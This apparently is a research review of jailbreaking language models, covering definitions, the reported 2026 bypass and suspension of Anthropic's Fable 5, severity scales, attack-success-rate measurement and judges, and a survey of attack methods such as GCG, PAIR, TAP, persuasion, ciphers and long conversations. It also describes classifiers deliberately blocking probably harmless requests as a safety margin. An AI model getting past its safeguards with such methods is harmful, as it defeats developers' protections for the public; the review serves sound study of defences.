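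A fine-tuning attack changes the model but not the request. If M′ is the retrained model, the attack succeeds when J(M′(P), P) = true. Xu and colleagues exclude fine-tuning attacks from their threat model because they want to study failures that arise from the model's own behaviour. They also exclude prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. These exclusions limit the scope of their study, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can use either attack to get equally harmful answers.

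Some models answer P as it stands. These cases are not jailbreaks, because a jailbreak requires that M would normally refuse P. The answer may still be dangerous, but the cause is a gap in the safety training or the developer's decision to allow such requests. The same prompt and answer can therefore be a jailbreak of one company's model and ordinary use of another's.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

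The formula concerns one request, but attackers and developers both want to know how many requests the same T unlocks. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of forbidden requests, and a narrow one for only a few. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, gives an early example of a universal jailbreak. Soon after ChatGPT's launch, users could add a text known as "Do Anything Now" to almost any question, whether about cyberattacks, weapons or forbidden sexual content, and get an answer.

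Anthropic uses the word more narrowly in its June statement, for a jailbreak that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. A technique that unlocked all of hacking and nothing in chemistry would qualify. CNAS does not require jailbreaks to cross domains either, but its severity scale ranks those that do higher. Neither organisation specifies what share of requests T must unlock. To interpret a claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, readers therefore need to know which requests the testers tried and how long they spent.

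It also matters whether T is a fixed text or a procedure. The triggers that Wallace and colleagues found were fixed strings, and CNAS likewise requires the same added text to work across requests. But T could be a program that searches for a new prompt for each request. Such a program might work on nearly every request even if each prompt it found worked on only a few. Blocking one of those prompts would do little to stop the program.

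### Hard cases

A user might paste in a page of dangerous instructions and ask the model to repeat it. If the model does, its answer fulfils P and the judge returns "true", even though the user already had every word. One fix is for the judge to ignore anything already in T(P). Copying would then never count as a jailbreak, but correcting a mistake in the pasted text or supplying a missing step would. This fix doesn't suit every kind of harm. For example, a developer may not want its model to produce abuse of a named person, even if the user supplied the words.

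The opposite problem arises when an attacker splits a forbidden question into innocent ones, asks q₁, q₂ and so on separately, and combines the answers. J(M(qᵢ), P) is false for each question because no single answer fulfils P, but the combined answers do. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, built an attack of this kind and found that it extracted dangerous knowledge more effectively than ordinary jailbreaks. They treat it as a separate threat from jailbreaking because the attacker infers the forbidden information from permitted answers instead of forcing the model to state it. They propose measuring how much the answers together reveal about the forbidden question, and prove that any defence that limits this leakage also makes the model less useful.

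Their distinction seems right, and it means a developer could stop every jailbreak and its model could still reveal forbidden knowledge. A conversation that starts with harmless questions and leads the model step by step to the forbidden answer is still a jailbreak, because the model eventually gives that answer.

A fluent but wrong answer should not count. Xu and colleagues require the answer to fulfil the malicious intent behind P, and instructions for a device that doesn't work don't fulfil it. Working instructions are hard to tell from faulty ones, because a judge who knows no chemistry may accept any confident, well-organised recipe. Many answers are also partly right. In its later account, Anthropic treats this as a matter of degree. If a technique produces many outputs and only an expert could pick out the ones that work, the attacker gains less because they still have to supply the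 expertise.

The definition makes no exception for help that the attacker could have got from another model just by asking. If Fable would refuse P, but T(P) gets Fable to fulfil it, that is a jailbreak, even if a weaker model would have answered P straight away. Whether such a jailbreak matters is a separate question, which Anthropic and the US government disagreed about in June 2026.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

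Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials on the evening of June 11 that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

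On June 12 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

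According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypass led Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In its defence, Anthropic reports that it ran the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Since blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 anyway, an attacker may have gained little from the bypass.

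Anthropic's other argument was that its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls these blocked but probably harmless requests a safety margin, and it made Fable's wider than any earlier model's. In Anthropic's terms, a minor jailbreak gets into this margin or a little beyond it, a narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic judged that every jailbreak of Fable reported by June 30 was minor.

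If a developer blocks some harmless requests to leave a wide safety margin, getting the model to answer one of them can also be counted as a jailbreak. A cautious developer may therefore see more reported jailbreaks than a lax one, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

The comparison with other models is the stronger of the two arguments, though Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Anthropic also showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security, and she told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. The argument from the margin fits the vulnerability-finding better than the exploit code, because Anthropic's later account lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable should block, while the margin overlaps mainly with low-risk ones.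 For the one answer that contained exploit code, the case for calling the jailbreak minor seems to rest on other models having produced it too.

Officials saw a different risk. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a partner trusted by both sides had got through the guardrails separating Fable from the full abilities of Mythos. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he argued that a bypass to a cyberweapon could hardly be minor, and that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as one. Administration officials went further in Fox Business' *Trump admin says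 Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which reported that the workaround had opened the more advanced model's full cyber abilities.

Anthropic's published tests contradict that last claim, but the government's basic worry is reasonable, because only the safeguards separate Fable from Mythos. Showing that a technique works on a few minor flaws doesn't prove that it works only on those. Anthropic's later account also draws on two weeks of work with the government and Amazon that it had not yet done on June 12. If the bypass had turned out to be broad, a delay could have been harmful.

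The two sides also disagree about what happened that day. Sacks said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix it, and that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes. The news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Nolan notes that the basis for this suspicion was unclear. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with it.

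In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. The government's evaluation would be the best evidence for its side, but Kessler's reported answers did not include its findings.

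The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also stops more coding requests that are harmless. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. The settlement doesn't show who was right about how severe the bypass was, because Anthropic had reason to accept such terms either way.

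### Grading severity

The Amazon technique was a jailbreak by the formal definition, because it got Fable to give help that Anthropic had built it to withhold. The two sides disagreed about how much that mattered and had no agreed scale for judging it. CNAS proposed one on June 26, while Fable was still offline. Anthropic outlined its own four days later and published a fuller draft after Fable's return. Both scales have four criteria, and Anthropic is developing its own with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

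| What it measures | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How far the attacker gets beyond what is already available | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many tasks or requests the technique works on | Breadth | Universality |
| How easily others can obtain it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Ease of weaponization | No separate criterion |
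| Whether it works in one exchange, a long conversation or extended work by an agent | No separate criterion | Depth |

The matches are approximate. Anthropic's draft covers only cybersecurity, so its breadth criterion counts kinds of attack and targets, while universality in the CNAS scheme can extend across unrelated fields. Depth matters because serious cyberattacks take many steps. CNAS notes that the UK's AI Security Institute took hours to find a jailbreak of Fable that worked in single exchanges, but days to extend it to longer agent tasks. Anthropic's draft includes some of depth under breadth, on the grounds that a broader technique is more likely to cover every step of an attack.

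CNAS leaves the four judgements separate, while Anthropic adds its four scores and converts the total into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. With this method, a technique that is broad, easy and public could outscore one that gives a few experts something truly dangerous. The draft therefore treats the calculated level as a minimum, which assessors may raise if, for instance, a narrow technique has exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software.

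If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is only informational. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, assuming no other tool could, would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw, so any severity rating needs a date.

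On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would probably be CJS-0, since other models could produce everything it yielded. On the officials' account, it would score high for capability gain and breadth, and the suspected Chinese use would also raise its discoverability score. The scale can't settle that disagreement, but it shows which facts are in dispute. It also matters who establishes those facts. Anthropic, whose product was in question, drafted the scale with partners that include the company that reported the bypass. CNAS wants two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other developers' models. In June, this would have directly tested the main claim in Anthropic's defence, which was that GPT-5.5 and older models could do what Fable had done.

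## What an attack success rate measures

Severity scales grade one jailbreak at a time. Researchers who compare many attacks or models usually report the attack success rate, a percentage. Xu and colleagues reviewed 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, and 20 of them assessed attacks by this rate alone. The rate resembles robust accuracy, but it depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets and on who decides whether an answer counts as a success.

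### How attempts add up

Suppose a tester has n harmful requests, P₁ to Pₙ, and may try each one up to K times. Let yᵢₜ be the model's answer on attempt t at request Pᵢ, and let J be the judge. The attack success rate is then

ASR = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[J(yᵢₜ, Pᵢ) = true for some t ≤ K].

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the judge accepts at least one answer to Pᵢ, and 0 otherwise. The formula therefore gives the share of requests on which the attack succeeded at least once. If the judge accepts an answer to 25 of 50 requests, the rate is 50%, whether the attacker needed one attempt per request or a hundred.

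Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) use this version in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. Xu and colleagues also call their measure the attack success rate, but they divide successful attempts by all attempts, so it does not rise just because the attacker keeps trying.

The two can differ greatly. If every attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, and

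P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

With p = 0.01, a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time. The chance that all 90 attempts fail is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 0.40, so an attacker who tries 90 times succeeds at least once about 60% of the time. With 400 attempts the figure rises to 98%, although the attack itself is no better.

Real requests are not equally hard, which affects the success rate over repeated attempts. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time on half the requests and never on the other half. The average is still 1% per attempt, but the success rate after 90 attempts is now about 42%, because repeated attempts only help with the first half. Many attacks also adjust each prompt based on the previous answer, so their attempts aren't independent.

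Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna, a small open-weight model, and showed how much the number of attempts can affect the success rate. One attack wraps the request in a science-fiction story, and the other rewords it repeatedly. The story attack had a success rate of 32% with one answer per request, and the rewording attack had a rate of 64% with up to 25. When each attack was allowed at most five answers, the story attack's rate rose to 66% and the rewording attack's fell to 16%. The rewording attack also went from five separate searches to one, which may explain part of its fall.

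Attacks that use the same number of answers can also differ in how much computation they need. A gradient-based attack in the same study ran for 250 rounds, with 512 candidate changes in each, but then submitted only one finished prompt per request, which counts as a single attempt in the formula.

### Who decides what counts

The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases, and any answer that contains none of them counts as a success. This method takes little compute and anyone can repeat it exactly, but an answer can avoid every phrase on the list and still be useless. An earlier paper reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce this in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), the answers were mostly empty or incoherent.

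Their alternative, StrongREJECT, measures how much an answer would help the attacker. A language model reads the original request and the answer, and gives three ratings. It marks whether the answer is a refusal (1 for yes, 0 for no) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the last two so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) · (specific + convincing)/2.

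A refusal always scores 0. An answer with 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5)/2, or 0.625. The model is also instructed to treat an answer as a refusal if it contains nothing that would help with the request, even if it sounds willing.

To check the method, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers on the same scale from 0 to 1. Searching for refusal phrases overstated the human score by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01. When used to rank jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 Turbo, the phrase search also tended to put the less useful ones first. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT's.

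Nguyen and colleagues used both kinds of judge and a trained classifier to score eight attacks on three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used 50 requests, so each attack has 150 combinations of request and model. The table shows results for four of the attacks, the average of all eight, and the same requests without a jailbreak.

| Attack | Success by refusal phrases | Success by trained classifier | Success by StrongREJECT criteria |
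|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Rewording by a second model | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| No jailbreak | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranked first among the eight attacks under two judges and last under the third. The researchers read Vicuna's final answers to this attack and found that in 31 of the 50, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. These answers contain no refusal but also no help, so 2.7% is the better estimate of the attack's success rate.

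The other rows are harder to interpret. No judge was consistently the strictest, since the classifier rejected every answer to the story attack while the StrongREJECT criteria accepted more than a third. Some attacks produced several answers, and each procedure chose among them differently, so the judges did not always score the same ones. Persuasion's first place under the StrongREJECT criteria is also somewhat suspect, because the judge model, Qwen3-30B, had written the persuasive prompts. Souly and colleagues used a different model in their accuracy checks, so their results may not hold for Qwen3-30B. The last row includes 12 requests that Vicuna answered without any jailbreak, which by the usual definition cannot count as jailbreaks.

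The judges therefore need testing too. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six of them on two sets of answers that people had already labelled. On the set that included refusals, JADES, a judge that splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each, agreed with people 92.3% of the time. StrongREJECT agreed 89.5% of the time, and the classifier from the HarmBench benchmark 88.3%. The developers of JADES also assembled that set, which may partly explain its lead, but it came first on the other set too.

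The other set excluded refusals and kept only substantial answers. The judge from JailbreakBench, another common benchmark, classified 85.5% of these correctly, but most of them were failed attacks, and people agreed with only 64.7% of the successes it reported. Xu and colleagues found that language-model judges often rely on surface cues, such as an answer that opens with "sure", and misjudge harmful content inside fiction. Their best judge, which combines several language models, came within 0.34 percentage points of the success rate that people measured. It used 18 times as many tokens as Llama Guard, a safeguard classifier that was off by 8.33 points.

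A judge that is accurate enough to score single answers may not be accurate enough when an attack gets many attempts per request, because each failed attempt is another chance for the judge to record a false success. If the judge wrongly accepts a failed answer with probability f, and its mistakes are independent, it will accept at least one of K failed answers with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᴷ. JADES had the lowest rate of false acceptances in Mu's comparison, 5.8% on the set with refusals. At that rate, an attack that never works would get a success rate of about 70% from 20 attempts per request. The true inflation would probably be smaller, because a judge's mistakes on similar answers are unlikely to be independent.

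The last experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows both effects. They sent Llama 2, a 2023 model, the same 50 requests with no jailbreak, 100 times each, at a common default setting for randomness. When they had asked only once, none of the three judges recorded a success. After 100 tries, the success rate was 100% by refusal phrases, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the StrongREJECT criteria. Some of the answers without refusal phrases were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. One of the researchers read the answers and informally estimated the rate at about 42%, close to the StrongREJECT figure. Much of the rise from zero therefore seems to be real, which suggests that safety training had made harmful answers rare without ruling them out.

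### What the attacker obtains

StrongREJECT gives higher scores to answers that are specific and convincing, but a wrong answer can be both. Researchers also usually don't have a version of the model without safety training to check how good its answer could have been.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around both problems by using harmless questions with known answers. They took models that were good at school mathematics and biology questions and made them refuse those subjects, either with a standing instruction or by further training. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights they could not change, they reworded the mathematics so that it seemed dangerous, for example by counting bombs instead of fruit. Then they jailbroke the models and marked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as

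tax = (U₀ − Uⱼ)/U₀,

where U₀ is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse, and Uⱼ is its accuracy on the questions it answers under the jailbreak. Refusals don't enter into Uⱼ, so the tax is separate from the success rate.

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems. Under PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewording the request until the target answers, it lost 91% of that accuracy, leaving about 8%. Showing the model a long series of example answers reduced its accuracy very little. Reversing the instruction to refuse also had little effect on accuracy, which means the refusals had not damaged the model's underlying ability. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered more than 99% of the reworded problems under two of the attacks, but its accuracy fell by up to 26%.

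Ranking jailbreaks by success rate can mislead, because there was no clear link between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced the model's accuracy. The share of all questions answered correctly is the success rate times Uⱼ, the accuracy on questions where the jailbreak works. An attack that always gets an answer but leaves accuracy at 8% yields correct answers to 8% of the questions, while one that works a fifth of the time and leaves accuracy at 94% yields correct answers to almost 19%.

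Souly and colleagues had found a similar pattern a year earlier. They tested 37 jailbreaks on a model that didn't refuse requests because its safety training had been removed, and on GPT-4o answering ordinary exam questions. In both cases, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in other tests tended to make the answers worse.

These results might suggest that jailbroken models are less dangerous than they look. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this holds for stronger models. They tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of science questions, mostly about biology. Many of the jailbreaks came from people attacking Anthropic's deployed safeguards, and 19 of the 28 hide the request in a cipher. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept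 the best result, as a determined attacker would.

The table gives the weakest model and the strongest configuration. The sets are ordered by how much the models gained from reasoning before answering, from almost nothing for the first to about 25 percentage points for the last.

| Question set | Haiku 4.5: normal, jailbroken | Loss | Opus 4.6 at maximum effort: normal, jailbroken | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
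| Biosecurity knowledge | 82.2%, 55.1% | 33% | 89.9%, 87.8% | 2% |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7%, 37.5% | 30% | 66.7%, 66.7% | 0% |
| Virology | 47.9%, 32.7% | 32% | 71.9%, 67.4% | 6% |
| DNA cloning | 57.6%, 39.7% | 31% | 97.0%, 73.2% | 25% |
| Graduate-level science | 64.6%, 39.1% | 39% | 92.4%, 87.3% | 6% |
| Average loss | | 33.1% | | 7.7% |

Opus 4.6 with a jailbreak did better on every question set than Haiku 4.5 without one. Most of Opus 4.6's average performance loss came from the cloning questions, and its loss on the other four sets averaged about 3.5%. Across all the models, jailbreaks reduced performance by 21.8% on the graduate-level questions, which need the most reasoning, and by 12.0% on biosecurity knowledge, which is mainly recall. The authors treat this pattern as suggestive because the five sets also differ in other ways and Haiku 4.5 did badly on all of them.

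This contradicts Nikolić and colleagues, who found that the tax was about as high for a Llama model with 405 billion weights as for one with 8 billion. The choice of attacks may explain much of the difference. A cipher preserves the whole question, and a stronger model can decode it. Zhu and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. When a second model rewords the question, as in PAIR, it may drop or distort something that even a more capable target cannot restore.

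Zhu and colleagues measured only how much jailbreaks lower a model's performance, using questions that the models would have answered anyway. Most of the 28 jailbreaks would not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, but one that would, a prefix found by automated search, lowered Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%. The loss may be larger on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals carried out biology research tasks with tools, and nine jailbreaks lowered its score by an average of 40%. The researchers had adapted these jailbreaks only roughly to the new setting, so a better attacker might lose less performance. They advise developers not to count on this loss when arguing that a model is safe, and the evidence supports that advice for question answering.

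### Robust accuracy as a success rate

It is possible to turn robust accuracy into an attack success rate. A jailbreak starts from a request that the model would normally refuse, so the equivalent for a classifier is a picture that it would normally label correctly. The success rate is the share of those pictures that the attack spoils:

1 − (robust accuracy)/(clean accuracy).

The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly and 73.71% under attack, so the attack success rate is 1 − 73.71/93.68, or about 21%. The rate is 24% for the leading ImageNet network and 100% for a network with no special training.

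That 21% is not comparable with any figure for a language model. It holds only for changes of up to 8/255. Jailbreaks have no such bound, and the number of attempts is a poor substitute for it. The pictures are also an ordinary test set, while people choose harmful requests by hand. Souly and colleagues, for example, kept only requests that leading models refused at the time, and a different selection would have given different rates.

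The two numbers are also subject to different errors. A stronger attack could only raise the classifier's 21%. The increase would probably be small because AutoAttack already uses gradients, which work well on images, though tailored attacks have lowered the accuracy scores of some other leaderboard entries. A jailbreak success rate can be too low because the attack was weak, or too high because the judge counted failed attempts as successes, and the percentage alone doesn't show which error is larger.

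Comparisons between language models have some of the same problems. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many claims that one system is safer than another, or one attack stronger, are based on comparing unlike quantities or on measurements that don't capture what they are supposed to.

### Average-case and worst-case claims

Robust accuracy takes the worst case for each picture and averages over all the pictures. The success rate of one jailbreak, tried once on each request, is also an average over requests, but it doesn't take the worst case for each one. It measures how well that particular prompt works on a typical request and doesn't show how well a better prompt could work.

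Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o. The best had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.74, and most scored below 0.3. If an attacker could use whichever jailbreak worked best on each request, the average rose to 0.95. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because taking the highest of 37 scores also favors scores that the judge set too high by mistake. A test with only one of the weaker jailbreaks would have made GPT-4o look fairly safe.

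A developer who claims that a model refuses nearly all harmful requests is making an average-case claim, which allows for a few failures. A single working prompt refutes a worst-case claim, such as the claim that no prompt can extract a certain piece of knowledge. Even translation, which has the lowest average in the StrongREJECT column at 2.7%, produced an answer that the judge accepted in four of 150 cases. The average is the relevant number for someone who copies a jailbreak from the internet and tries it once, but it is a poor guide to what an attacker with time to keep trying can achieve.

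Nguyen and colleagues suggest plotting the success rate against the number of attempts. This would resemble reporting a classifier's robust accuracy at several values of ε. A curve that stays low is better evidence of safety than one that starts low and climbs, and a single percentage cannot distinguish them. The curve would still describe only the attacks that someone thought to try.

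## Prompt attacks on language models, in text and in images

An attacker can fool an image classifier with an algorithm that uses the gradient to determine how to change each pixel. Gradients help much less with choosing words, so the attacks that get past a chatbot's refusals tend to come from people, or from other language models that rewrite prompts much as a person would. When a language model also accepts images, the pixel-changing methods that fooled image classifiers work on it too.

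### Searching through pixels and through words

Besides having to swap whole tokens, someone who searches for a text has no exact goal. An attack on a classifier can stop as soon as the label changes, but no formula measures how harmful an answer is. Attackers who use gradients on text therefore optimise a stand-in for harm. They choose a short opening t that the model would write if it were going along with the request P, and search for extra tokens s that minimise

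L(s) = −ln p(t | P, s),

where p is the probability that the model starts its answer with t. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found that a model that starts with harmful text usually carries on without further pressure. The stand-in isn't perfect, though. In one of their tests a chatbot produced the abusive words they were after and then added that it was only kidding.

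The search also takes a lot of computation. GCG, the best-known method of this kind, takes 500 steps with 512 queries to the model in each, according to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) in *The Attacker Moves Second*. That is 256,000 queries to find a suffix of 20 tokens. When Carlini and colleagues attacked models through images instead, they needed at most 500 steps, with one gradient calculation per step.

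Carlini and colleagues devised a test to tell whether a text attack fails because the model is robust or because the attack is weak. They fed GPT-2 huge numbers of token strings until they found some that made it produce a word it would otherwise choose about once in a million times. This gave them test cases that each had at least one known solution. They then tried two of the leading text attacks of the time on these cases. The better one, ARCA, solved 11% of them, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Its failures against chatbots were therefore poor evidence that the chatbots were robust, and the researchers conjectured that a stronger attack would break them.

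Small changes in wording can also have large and unpredictable effects. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, prepared attack prompts for seven small open models and then changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The new instructions described a personality, such as conscientious or extraverted, and had nothing to do with safety. One attack's success rate against Llama 2 rose from 2% to 58%, while another's against Llama 3.1 fell from 54% to as little as 2%. No personality was consistently safer than the others, and without an attack the models complied with none of the harmful requests under any personality. Such unpredictable effects make it hard to search for an attack by changing one token at a time, because a prompt that is close to working may look no better than one that is far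 from it.

People have some advantages over automated attacks. They can often guess from a refusal what triggered it, and then change the whole framing of a request at once. They also read the full answer, while a token search uses only the probability of its first few words. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of defended systems, the participants together succeeded in every scenario, while an automated search that used a language model to suggest changes succeeded in 69%. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because hundreds of them pooled their attempts. Even so, the result is the reverse of that for image classifiers, where algorithms that needed little compute broke defences far more effectively than any person could.

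### The main kinds of prompt attack

Most attackers write in whole sentences and need only a chat window. Two studies from 2026 show how well their attacks still work. Xu and colleagues tested thirteen attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested four kinds of attack on three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

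- Token search adds a string, often gibberish, that makes the model more likely to comply. GCG made the idea famous in 2023, when strings built on open models also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, recount this result but point to a later paper that challenges it. Nasr and colleagues now consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend other methods.
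- A second language model can rewrite the request after each refusal. PAIR did this in 2023, and the title of the paper that introduced it promised jailbreaks "in twenty queries". A variant from the same year, TAP, follows several lines of rewriting at once and drops the weak ones. It was the strongest attack in Franco's tests.
- Role-play and persuasion give the model a part to play or a reason to help. The "Do Anything Now" text is an early example, and fixed texts like it now almost never work on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. PAP, from 2024, has a language model write a new persuasive version of each request, and this still works on some models.
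- Disguises hide the request in a cipher, a less common language or a harmless-looking task such as completing some code. Several date from 2023. Fixed ciphers have faded, but disguising a request as another task was the most successful method in Xu and colleagues' benchmark.
- In a long conversation, the attacker starts with innocent questions and works towards the forbidden one. Several such attacks appeared in 2024. One of them, ActorBreaker, succeeded on 53% of requests to OpenAI's o1-mini, a model that resisted most other attacks.
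- A prompt can also contain many examples of a model complying, which makes the model more likely to comply with the next request. Anil and colleagues described this many-shot attack in 2024. Franco included a short version, with only a few examples, among the fixed disguises that hardly ever worked, but neither study tried the long version.
- Sheer repetition sends the same request again and again with small random changes to the text. BON, the best-known version, dates from 2024. It had the lowest average success rate of the thirteen attacks, though the result of any such attack depends heavily on how many tries the tester pays for.

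### Thirteen attacks on ten models

Xu and colleagues took their requests from HarmBench, a standard set released in early 2024. The table shows one attack of each kind they tested, with results for an early model and two models from 2025.

| Kind of attack | Example | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen3-235B | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token search | LLM-Adaptive, 2024 | 95.0% | 5.0% | 95.0% | 57.7% |
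| Rewriting by a second model | PAIR, 2023 | 67.5% | 14.0% | 80.0% | 50.2% |
| Persuasion | PAP, 2024 | 62.5% | 15.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% |
| Disguise as another task | ReNeLLM, 2023 | 83.0% | 79.5% | 81.0% | 66.6% |
| Cipher | CipherChat, 2023 | 9.5% | 42.5% | 50.0% | 27.4% |
| Long conversation | ActorBreaker, 2024 | 70.0% | 35.5% | 64.5% | 61.4% |
| Repetition | BON, 2024 | 42.5% | 4.5% | 10.0% | 18.1% |
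| Average of all thirteen attacks | | 59.2% | 23.2% | 61.8% | 44.1% |

The models with the lowest averages were o1-mini at 16.8%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 23.2% and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 23.6%. Xu and colleagues credit newer safety training and more extensive testing, and describe a clear gap between older and newer models. Their figures only partly support this, since Qwen3-235B, released in 2025, did slightly worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023. In this set, a model's developer seems to matter at least as much as its release date.

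The averages also make the best models look safer than they were. For each of the ten models, at least one of the thirteen attacks worked on at least 64% of requests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted token search and repetition, but ReNeLLM succeeded against it on almost 80% of requests. ReNeLLM also succeeded on 68.5% of requests to o1-mini. The most successful attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash was a different one, which worked on 64% of requests.

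Some of the very low success rates may reflect attackers' limited access to a model more than the model's safety. LLM-Adaptive relies on the probabilities a model gives to its tokens. Its success rate was 5% or less on four commercial models and over 90% on all the others, including every open model. A company can hide those probabilities from its users, which would weaken the attack without changing how the model responds to an effective attack prompt.

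Attacks that used far more tokens weren't much more successful. On a small Llama model, Xu and colleagues measured about 444,000 tokens per request for LLM-Adaptive, about 74,000 for PAIR, and fewer than 900 for CodeAttacker, which puts the request into a fixed programming template. Across the ten models, CodeAttacker succeeded 54.6% of the time, three percentage points less than LLM-Adaptive.

Xu and colleagues also built prompts on four models and tried them on three others. LLM-Adaptive's prompts worked 43% of the time, PAP's 36% and CipherChat's 4%. PAIR's prompts did better on the new models than on the ones they were built for. The new models were fairly small, and Xu and colleagues suggest that a prompt written to get past strong safety training may easily get past weaker training, even if it failed on the model it was built for.

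### Opus 4.8 and Fable

The newest model in that benchmark dates from 2025. Franco, at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Anthropic's 2026 models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including hate speech, malware and child safety. An open model that does not refuse requests wrote the attacks without help from a human expert. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

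| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search by a second model (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewriting by a second model (PAIR) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
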